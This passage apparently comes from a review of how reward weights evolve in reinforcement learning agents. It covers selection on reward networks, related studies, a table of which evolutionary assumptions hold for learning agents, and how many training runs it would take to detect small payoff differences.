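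Selection began after 4 million steps, before agents had finished learning, and continued as they trained. Successful agents passed on their learned policies as well as their reward networks. An agent could therefore succeed because it had inherited a good policy, even if its reward network would have worked badly for an agent learning from scratch. In the shared arrangement, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each reward network with many policies.

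No known follow-up to the 2019 paper, published in 2025 or 2026, evolves the rewards of deep reinforcement learning agents. Wei and colleagues cite that paper but chose their agents' preferences by hand. Rosseau and colleagues used simpler learners and set the weights by genetic similarity, so selection did not act on the weights.

### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption | With learning agents | Still untested |
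|---|---|---|
| Agents reach an equilibrium of their weighted game | Holds for Leimar and McNamara's learners but not for Dridi and Akçay's. In repeated games, the learning rule affects which equilibrium agents reach. | Whether deep reinforcement learning agents with different evolved weights reach an equilibrium |
| Agents learn before selection acts | Fails when learning time is short, which favours selfish learning | How the weight that evolves in deep reinforcement learning agents depends on training time |
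| Agents adjust to a partner's weight | Can hold without visible weights if partners stay together. Fails if partners change too often or use fixed actions. | Whether complements lead to altruism and substitutes to spite when deep reinforcement learning agents evolve in lasting pairs |
| Small changes in weight have predictable effects on payoffs | Cheikbossian and Peña calculated these effects from equilibrium formulas, without learning | Whether weights branch in a population of deep reinforcement learners |

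Testing for branching would be difficult because the payoff differences are small. In Cheikbossian and Peña's game with σ = 0.1, a newcomer with a weight of −0.60 earned about 3% more than residents. In Commons Harvest, total reward varied between training runs by about 8% at r = 0.4. With that much variation, an experimenter would need roughly 130 runs of each type for an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting the 0.4% gain from a visible weight of ⅓ in Bester and Güth's game would take more than 6,000 runs of each type.
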